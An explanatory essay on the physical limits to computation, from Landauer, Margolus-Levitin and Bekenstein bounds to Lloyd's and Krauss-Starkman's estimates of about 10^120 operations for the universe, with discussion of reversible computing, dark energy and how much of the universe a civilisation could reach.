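# Physical limits on computation in the universe, and whether they limit intelligence

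## What does physics limit when it limits computation?

Quantum mechanics, thermodynamics and relativity place physical limits on any machine that processes information. These laws cap its speed and memory, and they set a minimum for the heat it gives off and the delay between its parts. Because the limits follow from general laws, they apply to silicon chips, brains and devices not yet invented. The limits engineers usually discuss, by contrast, change whenever someone finds a better material or circuit.

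Two recurring questions are whether there is a maximum amount that anyone could ever compute and, if so, how far off it is. The answers are given as enormous numbers in unfamiliar units, and confusing the units can easily make an estimate wrong by several powers of ten.

### Units, rates and totals

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two alternatives such as 0 and 1. Physicists measure computation in operations, which are elementary logical steps such as flipping one bit. AI researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. One FLOP takes many elementary operations, since even a small multiplication uses hundreds of logic gates. In AI, "compute" means an amount of computation, available or used. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^15 is three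 orders of magnitude above 10^12.

Compute can be measured as a rate, in operations per second, or as a total over the whole time a machine runs. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates that one kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole could in principle perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. But such a small black hole would evaporate in roughly 10^-19 seconds, so it would perform only about 10^32 operations in total. The most famous number in the field, 10^120 operations, is also a total. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) gives it as the most the universe can have performed so far.

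### Four limits

Most of the argument relies on four limits. In the table, E is the energy in the machine, R is its radius and T is the temperature of its surroundings in kelvin. The other letters are constants, where c is the speed of light (3 × 10^8 metres per second), ħ or "h-bar" is Planck's constant h divided by 2π (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Reversible computing means computing without erasing information.

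| Limit | Formula | Does it depend on temperature? | Does reversible computing escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolus-Levitin (speed) | at most 2E/πħ operations per second | No | No |
| Bekenstein (memory) | at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | No | No |
| Landauer (heat) | at least kT ln 2 joules per erased bit | Yes, in proportion | Yes, except for correcting errors |
| Light speed (delay) | at least 2R/c seconds from side to side | No | No |

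### Energy and speed

The idea of such a ceiling goes back to Hans-Joachim Bremermann. In *Self-Organizing Systems* (1962) he conjectured that a gram of matter, including its power supply, can process at most 2 × 10^47 bits per second, whether in a machine or an organism. The reasoning behind Bremermann's limit is that mass is a form of energy (E = mc²) and quantum theory relates energy to frequency. Dividing mc² by Planck's constant, h, gives about 1.4 × 10^47 cycles per second for one gram. Critics objected, as Lloyd recounts, that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, though his number has held up better than his argument for it.

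*The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) proves that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from the one it started in. Full distinguishability matters because a flipped bit is useless unless something can tell it from an unflipped one. A quantum state is a blend of components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state changes as the components drift out of step. The simplest blend with average energy E is half at zero energy and half at 2E. After h/4E seconds, its upper component has gone through half a cycle, and the blend is fully distinguishable from its starting state. No other blend with the same average energy reaches a fully distinguishable state sooner. The maximum rate is therefore one flip every h/4E seconds, or 2E/πħ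 flips per second, which is about 6 × 10^33 per second for each joule.

Earlier results had tied the minimum time for a change to the spread in a system's energy. But a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, so the older formula did not cap how fast such a system could change. The 1998 proof closed this gap by bounding the speed by average energy. Margolus and Levitin also showed that only a system alternating between two states can reach the full rate. A long run through many different states goes half as fast, at about 3 × 10^33 changes per second per joule. Lloyd uses the higher figure, and a factor of two hardly matters on this scale. Parallel computing does not raise the total rate, because dividing the same energy equally among a million gates makes each gate run at a millionth of the speed.

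The Margolus-Levitin theorem is secure, and physicists are still refining it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) works out exactly which systems reach the limit. Whether the theorem caps computing is less clear. It limits how fast a system can move between distinguishable states, and Lloyd's use of it assumes that every operation produces a new one. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) built a theoretical counterexample. His machine's progress through its program is a broad wave, spread over about as many steps as the program has, which travels from start to finish. The machine as a whole passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is, so the number of operations per second for a given energy grows with the length of the program, without limit.

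Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no maximum speed for computation. A maximum also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast signals can cross it. The simplest version of his design needs a separate quantum bit for every step of the program, so a long program takes a lot of space. His result weakens the case for 2E/πħ as an exact ceiling on computing, but it does not show that a kilogram of matter could exceed Lloyd's figure, because the Bekenstein bound limits packing and the speed of light limits signalling.

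### Information in a region

A region of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Storing more in the same space requires more distinct physical states, and therefore finer detail. Finer detail requires shorter wavelengths, which take more energy, so a fixed amount of energy allows only a limited number of states. Jacob Bekenstein derived a formula for this limit by studying black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy (the number of bits needed to specify its exact microscopic state, up to a constant) disappears from outside view, while the black hole's entropy grows with its surface area. If the object could hold more than a certain amount of information for its size and energy, the total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

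For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits (own calculation from 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), with R = 0.062 metres, E = 9 × 10^16 joules and ħc = 3.2 × 10^-26 joule-metres).

The Bekenstein bound is the least settled of the four. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes it as a conjecture and notes that it has many counterexamples if one counts only the energy of the fields inside a box and not that of the walls that hold them there. Bekenstein mostly meant the total energy of a complete system, including the walls, which rules out these cases. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2004), he examined several other supposed violations and found a reason why the bound survives each one. The dispute matters little for estimates of computing power, since any matter short of a black hole falls far below the bound for other reasons.

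### Heat, and how reversible computing avoids it

Landauer's limit concerns energy that leaves the machine as heat and has to be continually replaced, unlike the energy in the Margolus-Levitin formula, which stays in the machine and can be used again in the next second.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that only some logical steps must give off a minimum of heat, whereas John von Neumann had suggested around 1950 that every step must. Erasing a bit is one such step, because it turns either a 0 or a 1 into a 0. The underlying laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere, normally in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) puts this minimum at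 2.85 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003), Bennett largely grants this but defends the principle as a useful restatement. He rejects the stronger claim that a machine could erase information without producing heat. The proposed counterexample is a program that follows one of two branches and then returns to a common starting line. No step looks like erasure, but when the branches rejoin, the machine loses its record of which one it took, and Bennett argues that this step produces the heat.

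The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the coldest place available for dumping heat. It is about a hundred times lower in surroundings at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space today, than in a warm room. A refrigerator cannot reduce the total below this minimum, because pumping the heat out to warmer surroundings uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

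A computer can also avoid erasing information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and no information is lost. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that gates of this kind suffice for any computation. A reversible program runs forward, copies its answer into a blank register, and then runs backward, which returns its scratch memory to blank without erasing anything. In designs that work in thermal contact with their surroundings, the energy lost per step falls towards zero as the machine runs more slowly.

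Errors reduce the saving, because a machine that corrects its mistakes must erase the record of them. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that the amount of erasure therefore grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however rare the errors, though it may still be small. With an error rate ε, each step adds about ε log(1/ε) bits to erase. At one error in a trillion steps, this is 4 × 10^-11 bits per step (own calculation, with logarithms to base 2), about 25 billion times less than erasing a bit at every step.

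Hardware is far from any of this. Markov reported in 2014 that superconducting circuits had run below Landauer's limit but apparently did not scale up. He also noted that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them, where reversible logic saves no energy.

### Delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a large computer cannot react to each other instantly. The delay matters even in a desktop computer, because light travels only ten centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at three billion cycles per second. A signal would take about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and about 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit (own calculation, from diameters of 12,700 kilometres and 300 million kilometres). The parts of such a computer could all work at full speed while the signal travels.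 Large computers are therefore well suited to jobs that split into many independent pieces, but poorly suited to jobs in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applied the limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. Putting all of that energy into the Margolus-Levitin formula gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, usually rounded to 10^51.

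He estimated the memory from the entropy a litre can contain if all the energy in it is radiation, the most disordered form he could readily calculate, rather than from the Bekenstein bound. This gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and a memory of 2.1 × 10^31 bits, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the Bekenstein figure for the same litre. Each bit can then flip about 10^19 times per second. A single bit can flip some ten billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light needs to cross the machine, so the laptop works like a vast number of small computers running in parallel.

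The laptop's temperature already makes it impractical as a product. To reach the limit, it must convert its whole mass into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Running a program would require containing that plasma and controlling every particle in it. The machine can remove erroneous bits only by radiating them through its surface, and Lloyd calculates that this is fast enough only if errors occur in no more than about one in 10^10 operations. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts, about the entire output of the Sun, would flow through a box ten centimetres across. Lloyd took the heat as a reason to run the computer more slowly than physics permits.

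Gravity may also lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it three orders of magnitude below Lloyd's for parallel computation and nine orders below for serial computation.

A more conservative version of the laptop keeps its mass as ordinary matter instead of converting it to energy. A kilogram holds around 10^25 atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the laptop would perform 10^40 operations per second. This is also far beyond any foreseeable technology. Reading out even 10^23 bits through a channel that carries 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years. But this version does not require an explosion, and it is probably a better guide to what a kilogram could ever compute.

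Lloyd estimated that laptops in 2000 performed about 10^10 operations per second, forty orders of magnitude fewer than the ultimate laptop. Most of their energy was locked up in the mass of their atoms and not used for computation, and they used billions of electrons to store each bit. He noted that if speeds doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 250 years, but he called such sustained growth highly unlikely.

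### Where today's chips stand

Working hardware is usefully compared with Landauer's limit, because operators pay for electricity and cooling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, puts current AI chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives lower figures of up to 1.4 × 10^12 for Nvidia's H100 and 2.1 × 10^12 for Meta's MTIA. Those figures are for 16-bit numbers, and chips do more operations per joule on shorter ones, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still reports efficiency improving by roughly 40 per cent a year. Two years at that pace would double the 2024 figures, so 10^13 is still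 a fair order-of-magnitude estimate.

At 10^13 FLOP per joule, one FLOP uses 10^-13 joules. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor gives off about 10^-16 joules per logical operation, so a FLOP uses as much energy as roughly a thousand such operations. Each operation gives off about 35,000 times Landauer's limit, the minimum heat from erasing one bit, at room temperature (own calculation). To convert that limit into FLOP per joule, Forethought assumes eight-bit numbers. A FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, which loses eight bits, and intermediate steps raise the loss to about ten bits. This gives a ceiling of around 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about six orders of magnitude above present chips. The ceiling applies to machines that erase bits as they compute, and reversible machines could exceed it.

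## How much computation could the whole universe perform?

Two published estimates both come to about 10^120, but they measure different things. Lloyd estimated how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. *Universal Limits on Computation*, a 2004 paper by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, estimates how many bits a civilisation starting today could ever process.

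### The total for the past

Light has had only a finite time to travel since the Big Bang, so there is a greatest distance from which anything could have reached us. Cosmologists call it the particle horizon. Lloyd takes it to be ct, the distance light covers in the universe's age t, which makes the volume inside roughly c³t³. If matter has density ρ, the energy inside is about ρc² × c³t³. The Margolus-Levitin limit allows an energy E to perform about E/ħ operations per second, leaving out small factors. Multiplying by the age gives the total:

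operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

Lloyd uses a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds. The formula then gives 2 × 10^119 operations (own calculation), which he rounds to 10^120.

The formula can be simplified because the universe is close to its critical density, at which galaxies have just enough speed to keep moving apart forever. This density is about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting it for ρ gives t²c⁵/Għ, which equals (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the timescale on which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. The number of possible operations is therefore the square of the universe's age in Planck times. It grows as the square because, as the universe ages, there is more time to compute and more matter comes into view as light arrives from farther away.

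The hot early universe barely changes the answer. Radiation held most of the energy then, and the energy in any given region rises without limit as one looks further back. But the time available shrinks faster than the energy grows, so including this period at most doubles the total. Lloyd estimates that inflation, a proposed burst of very fast expansion at the start, contributed about 10^20 operations, give or take twelve orders of magnitude. Even the upper end of that range is negligible compared with 10^120.

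To estimate memory, Lloyd imagines turning all the matter into radiation, its most disordered form, and counts the bits needed to describe it. This gives 10^90 bits, which is the number of operations to the power 3/4. Gravity might store more, raising the total to about 10^120 bits under the holographic principle, a conjecture from black hole physics that the surface area of a region limits the information inside it. Lloyd warns that a firm figure must wait for a quantum theory of gravity. Each bit could have flipped 10^30 times since the Big Bang if there are 10^90 bits, or about once if there are 10^120 (own calculation).

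Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that all computers built by the time he wrote had performed about 10^31 operations. He interprets 10^120 as an upper limit on the number of operations any computer could have performed by now, even one made from everything in the observable universe, and as a lower limit on the number needed to simulate the universe's history exactly. He also suggests, more controversially, that the universe is itself a computer that has performed 10^120 operations, though the upper limit doesn't depend on this. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, he recalls that the suggestion drew "hate mail" from famous scientists and angry letters to the journal that had published him.

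### Why some sources give 10^122

Lloyd deliberately rounds loosely, ignoring a factor of 2π but not one of (2π)^6, which is about 60,000, so his answer can be off by an order of magnitude or two. Without rounding, an age of 13.8 billion years gives (t/t_P)² = 6.5 × 10^121 (own calculation, from 4.35 × 10^17 seconds divided by 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds), which is closer to 10^122 than to his 10^120.

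The particle horizon is also farther away than ct, because space kept expanding while the light travelled. Its radius is about 46 billion light years. Using that radius, a matter density of 2.8 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, and the small factors, the total comes to about 2 × 10^122 operations (own calculation: 9 × 10^70 joules, times 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, times 4.35 × 10^17 seconds). So 10^120 is probably a low estimate of the past total.

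Some sources use 10^122 as a limit on memory rather than computation. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* gives it as the most information the universe can hold. A commenter on the blog post *Moore's Law*, which discusses Krauss and Starkman's paper, treats it as the largest memory any physical computation could use.

### The total for the future

The future total depends on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that makes its expansion speed up. Dark energy makes up about 70 per cent of all energy, and in the standard model of cosmology its density never changes. Matter thins out as space expands, so dark energy eventually dominates. The expansion rate then settles at a constant value, H, and distances between galaxies double at regular intervals. Nothing sent from farther away than c/H can ever reach us. This distance, the cosmic event horizon, is about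 14 billion light years if H equals today's expansion rate.

Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that wants to gather as much energy as possible in one place. It sends out a spherical shell of self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation, for example by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the radiation home. Machines that travel beyond half the horizon distance can keep working, but their beams never reach home. The civilisation can therefore collect energy only from a sphere with half the horizon's radius and an eighth of its volume.

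Expansion also stretches the beams on their way back, which reduces their energy. If the matter lies at a fraction x of the horizon distance, the share of its energy that arrives is (1 − 2x)/(1 − x), so the loss grows from almost nothing for nearby matter to everything at x = 1/2. Krauss and Starkman put the average loss at another factor of eight, which leaves 1/64 of the energy in matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

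The second factor of eight looks too large, because their formula also lowers the density of matter to what it will be when the machines arrive, even though a region that expands with the universe keeps all its matter. Averaging (1 − 2x)/(1 − x) over the reachable sphere gives 0.36, so about 1/22 of the energy would get home (own calculation), which is only three times their figure. They also note that the energy collected would roughly double if the calculation allowed for the matter in today's universe, which keeps the expansion from being purely exponential.

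The remaining step is to find the lowest possible cost of processing a bit. An event horizon gives off faint heat radiation, much as a black hole does, so even empty space has a minimum temperature:

T = ħH/2πk ≈ 3 × 10^-30 kelvin

A machine can stay colder than this horizon temperature only by constantly using energy. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2 per bit, therefore falls no lower than 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, about 10^32 times less than at room temperature (own calculation). Dividing the harvested energy by this minimum gives Krauss and Starkman's total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits, from which they also derive a 600-year limit on Moore's law. Reaching that total requires waiting for the universe to cool before using the energy. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of space today, the same energy would erase only about 10^90 bits (own calculation).

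Krauss and Starkman also consider a distributed version, in which the machines compute where they are and send back only the results. This avoids losing energy in transit, but each machine must finish before it drops out of contact. A machine at fraction x of the horizon distance has (1/H) ln((1 − x)/x) to work, which is about 31 billion years at a tenth of the horizon distance (own calculation). Krauss and Starkman apply the Margolus-Levitin rate for the time available and put the total at about a sixth of what a central computer could process. Their formulas give about a ninth, because the sixth omits the ln 2 in the central total (own calculation). With either fraction, the distributed total is roughly 2 × 10^119 operations.

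### Why the totals nearly agree

| Calculation | Period | Matter counted | Limit applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Big Bang to now | All within the particle horizon | Margolus-Levitin | 10^120 operations |
| Krauss and Starkman, central computer | Now onwards, no deadline | Within half the event-horizon distance, less losses in transit | Landauer, at the horizon temperature | 1.35 × 10^120 bits |
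| Krauss and Starkman, distributed | Now until contact is lost | Within half the event-horizon distance | Margolus-Levitin | About 2 × 10^119 operations |

The agreement between Lloyd's total and the central one does not independently confirm either, because the two calculations have the same form. Apart from small factors, the energy in the region is c⁵t/G for the past and c⁵/GH for the future. Lloyd in effect divides this energy by ħ/t, the energy that would allow about one operation in the whole age of the universe. Krauss and Starkman divide it by kT, which is ħH/2π. Each total therefore reduces to the square of a time measured in Planck times, with t for the past and 1/H for the future.

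These times happen to be almost equal now, at 13.8 and 14.0 billion years. When the universe was a tenth of its current age, Lloyd's total was a hundredth of what it is now, but the horizon that dark energy would eventually set was the same. The printed figures also match partly by luck, because Krauss and Starkman keep their small factors, which multiply to about 0.02, whereas Lloyd rounds his away.

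### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's total and the distributed version both use the Margolus-Levitin rate, so both are open to Jordan's counterexample, the machine whose progress through its program is a broad wave.

Jordan adds idle steps at both ends of the program, so that the wave starts before the first real step and finishes after the last. In his worked example, the idle steps at each end are twice as many as the program's own steps, and measuring at the finish gives the completed answer at least 88 per cent of the time. A broad wave has very little energy. As the number of program steps, G, grows, the energy falls as 1/G² but the speed falls only as 1/G, so the speed per unit of energy rises in proportion to G.

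The steps stay in order even though the wave is so broad, because their timings are all correlated. The exact time of each step is very uncertain, but it always comes after the step before it.

Jordan thinks it unlikely that computers could run infinitely fast. He leaves open whether a machine's speed could grow without limit if both its energy and the strength of the interactions between its parts were capped. He also does not know whether his design could be made to tolerate noise.

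Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, pressed Jordan on the second point. Jordan's machine simulates a circuit and is not a complete algorithm, so Sinitsyn thought that the comparison "could be unfair". He also thought it unclear how to correct the machine's errors efficiently. He then proposed his own way past the limit. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and counts the 1s. It must answer 0 or n, choosing a number that is not the remainder when the count is divided by 2n. (If neither is the remainder, both answers are correct.) An ordinary computer has to move its counter to a distinguishable new state at every 1. Sinitsyn instead uses a single quantum bit as a dial and turns it by 1/n of a half-turn at every 1. No measurement can reliably tell neighbouring positions apart, but 0 and n lie opposite each other, so one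 measurement at the end rules out one of them. Each small turn needs only 1/n of the energy of a full flip in the same time.

Small errors in the turns add up, so longer strings require greater precision. Sinitsyn estimated that trapped ions could handle strings of about 10,000 characters with a 10 per cent chance of error. This example, though modest, supports Jordan's principle more than it undermines it.

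Woods (2024) proves in *Quantum Frequential Computing* that a limit still holds for computers whose logic does pass through a sequence of distinguishable states. Over a fixed running time, their rate of operations can rise at most in proportion to the power supplied. He also proves that designs approaching this limit exist in theory. A review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), repeats Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine computing speed. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) still derive the limit on operations directly from the Margolus-Levitin theorem and do not address Jordan's objection.

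The past total is therefore a good limit for computers that pass through a distinguishable state at every step, as all conventional ones do, but the proof has a gap for more exotic quantum machines.

### Reversible computing and the future total

Jordan's objection does not affect the figure of 1.35 × 10^120 bits, which relies on Landauer's limit. But Krauss and Starkman assume that every bit processed uses kT ln 2 of energy, whereas a reversible computer has to use that energy only for the bits it erases.

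If such a machine made one error in a trillion steps, the same energy would cover about 3 × 10^130 operations, ten orders of magnitude more than the supposed universal limit (own calculation, dividing 1.35 × 10^120 by the 4 × 10^-11 bits erased per step). The computation would take an immense time, but a central computer has no time limit. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the machine wastes energy, which is very optimistic. Even so, 1.35 × 10^120 is better understood as a limit on erasure than on computation.

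### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation with a finite store of energy could have an unlimited number of thoughts. The horizon temperature is also the main objection to this argument. Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling towards absolute zero, and astronomers did not yet know that its expansion was accelerating.

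His idea was that a mind could cool along with the universe, thinking more slowly but using less energy per thought. If both the rate of thinking and the energy per thought are proportional to the temperature T, the power required is proportional to T². If T falls in proportion to 1/t, the total number of thoughts is proportional to the sum of 1/t over all future time, which grows without limit. The total energy used is proportional to the sum of 1/t², which never exceeds a fixed amount.

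In Dyson's model, a creature that never rested would eventually overheat, because as its temperature T falls, the power it can radiate falls as T³ while the heat it produces falls only as T². Dyson proposed that the creatures hibernate, thinking in bursts and sleeping for a growing share of the time while the heat escaped. If the share of time they spend awake falls in proportion to T, their average rate of thought falls as T² and their average power use as T³. Letting T fall as 1/√t, where t is time, then still allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy.

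Krauss and Starkman replied in 2000, after observations of distant supernovae had shown that the universe's expansion is accelerating. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) summarises their argument that the universe cannot cool to nearly zero and that living things will eventually be unable to radiate their waste heat. The temperature T in Dyson's calculations stops falling at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. From then on, each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Hibernation does not help, because the universe is no colder when living things wake.

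The reply depends on thought being computation that erases information. A reversible mind could think more per joule, but it would still have to erase the record of its errors, so it would also run out of thoughts unless it could keep making errors rarer. In their 2004 paper, Krauss and Starkman say that a civilisation's lifetime is finite if consciousness is a form of computation. They add that nobody can yet say how long it would be, because the relationship between consciousness and computational complexity is unknown.

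### If dark energy is fading

Lloyd's total for the past does not depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. The future total and the reply to Dyson both hold only if dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements have cast some doubt on that.

The main evidence that dark energy changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, now about 500 million light years. DESI uses this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space was expanding at different times. In March 2025 the DESI team published an analysis of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that the data combined with the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big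 Bang, favoured changing over constant dark energy by 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue.

Chance alone would produce a 2.8-sigma result about once in 200 tries and a 4.2-sigma result about once in 37,000 (own calculation). Physicists normally claim a discovery at 5 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries. The preference was slightly weaker in the 2024 analysis, which used less than half as many objects and found 2.6 sigma with the microwave background.

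The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reports that six years of results from the Dark Energy Survey, which is separate from DESI, fitted two leading models of cosmology equally well. DESI announced in April that its five-year map contained more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, but according to Centrum.cz, the full analysis is not expected until 2027, so the larger map has no significance figure yet. The astrophysicist Kev Abazajian says in tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju* that the statistical significance is still too low and that the finding needs independent confirmation.

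Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) says that a later result has moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. But Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (November 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Constant dark energy remains a reasonable working assumption, but it is less secure than when Krauss and Starkman wrote.

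If dark energy grew stronger, the total amount of future computation would be much smaller. The horizon temperature would also rise with time, so it would be better to compute early. In one such case, distributed computing would outperform a central computer by a factor of up to 10^10.

Weakening dark energy would have the opposite effect. If its density fell to a quarter of the present value and stayed there, the final expansion rate would be half as high, so the horizon would be twice as far away and enclose eight times as much matter. The horizon temperature would also halve. Together, these changes would raise the future total about sixteenfold, to 2 × 10^121 bits (own rough calculation, scaling the formula for purely exponential expansion). If dark energy faded to nothing and the expansion continued, there would be no lasting event horizon and no minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman's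 limit would then no longer apply, and cosmology would no longer rule out Dyson's plan.

Dark energy might change so much that the expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch", which Schilling mentions as a remote possibility. Lloyd's formulas also cover this case. A shrinking universe compresses its radiation, so each region gains energy and can perform more operations per second. The total number of operations would be infinite only if the energy rose at least as fast as 1/t, where t is now the time left before the crunch. The energy rises only as 1/√t, so the total is finite.

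Another comment on *Moore's Law* points out that a civilisation might change the expansion of space. Krauss and Starkman's machines convert matter into radiation across billions of light years, yet their calculation assumes that this does not affect the expansion. The commenter also suggests a larger loophole, turning dark energy into matter or radiation. No known process does this, but if one existed, the calculated total of future computation would no longer hold.

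## How much of that could a civilisation actually use?

Krauss and Starkman reach their total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits by assuming that a civilisation leaves today at nearly the speed of light, converts all the matter it meets into energy, and uses none of that energy until space is as cold as it will ever get. Dropping either of the first two assumptions reduces the total by a few orders of magnitude, while dropping the third reduces it by about thirty.

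### What is within reach

A light signal sent from Earth today can eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, but none beyond. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It is the space inside the cosmic event horizon, defined by where our signals can reach instead of which signals can reach us. Krauss and Starkman calculated a smaller radius of 14 billion light years because they treated the expansion as already exponential. Its rate is still falling slightly towards a constant value. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

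Astronomers can therefore see many galaxies that nobody from Earth will ever visit. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, which means light from there arrives stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image from the Hubble Space Telescope, are farther away than that.

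The reachable region shrinks quickly at lower speeds. A ship that maintains a constant fraction f of light speed can travel f times as far as light and so reach f³ times as much matter. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. The ship would need to accelerate again to maintain its speed, because the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. In Ord's scenario, ships stop along the way and accelerate again.

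In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far probes could travel if they coasted after launch. Probes launched at 50 per cent of light speed would travel 4.0 billion light years and reach 116 million galaxies. At 80 per cent they would reach 760 million galaxies, and at 99 per cent, 4.1 billion. These counts include only bright galaxies, which is one reason they are lower than Ord's. Coasting makes a bigger difference at 50 per cent of light speed, where Ord's method would take a ship twice as far.

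Such a launch would take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending two fusion-powered probes to each of the 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's output, captured at one-third efficiency. Their estimate assumes that each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself, and no such machine exists. With a payload of 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still short compared with the journey.

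Much of the matter within reach may be useless as fuel. Ord points out that 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, an unidentified substance known only by its gravity, or thin gas between the galaxies. A civilisation that could use only the other 2 per cent would have about 7 × 10^65 joules (own calculation) instead of Krauss and Starkman's 3.5 × 10^67. Starlight would provide far less, under 4 × 10^62 joules, because stars will radiate less than 0.001 per cent of the total mass. Dropping matter into black holes would yield more energy than starlight, because the matter heats up as it spirals in and gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light.

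### What delay costs

The radius of the reachable universe, measured on today's map of the galaxies, shrinks by about one light year per year. About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. As a share of the whole, the loss is tiny at first:

| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
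| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

The Local Group consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours, which gravity holds together while the space around them expands. Ord sees little reason to hurry. A year's delay loses one part in five billion of what the ships could reach, but makes up for this if it makes the ships faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by the same fraction. He assumes that dark energy is constant, but expects that the distance they could reach would still be limited under any moderately different form that keeps the expansion accelerating.

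### What the same energy buys at different temperatures

The table shows how many bits a civilisation could erase with Krauss and Starkman's 3.5 × 10^67 joules at four temperatures (own calculation, dividing the energy by the Landauer limit, kT ln 2).

| Surroundings | Temperature | Least energy per erased bit | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 10^88 |
| Space today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 10^90 |
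| Space in roughly 300 billion years | 10^-8 K | 10^-31 J | 4 × 10^98 |
| Space at the horizon temperature | 3 × 10^-30 K | 2.6 × 10^-53 J | 10^120 |

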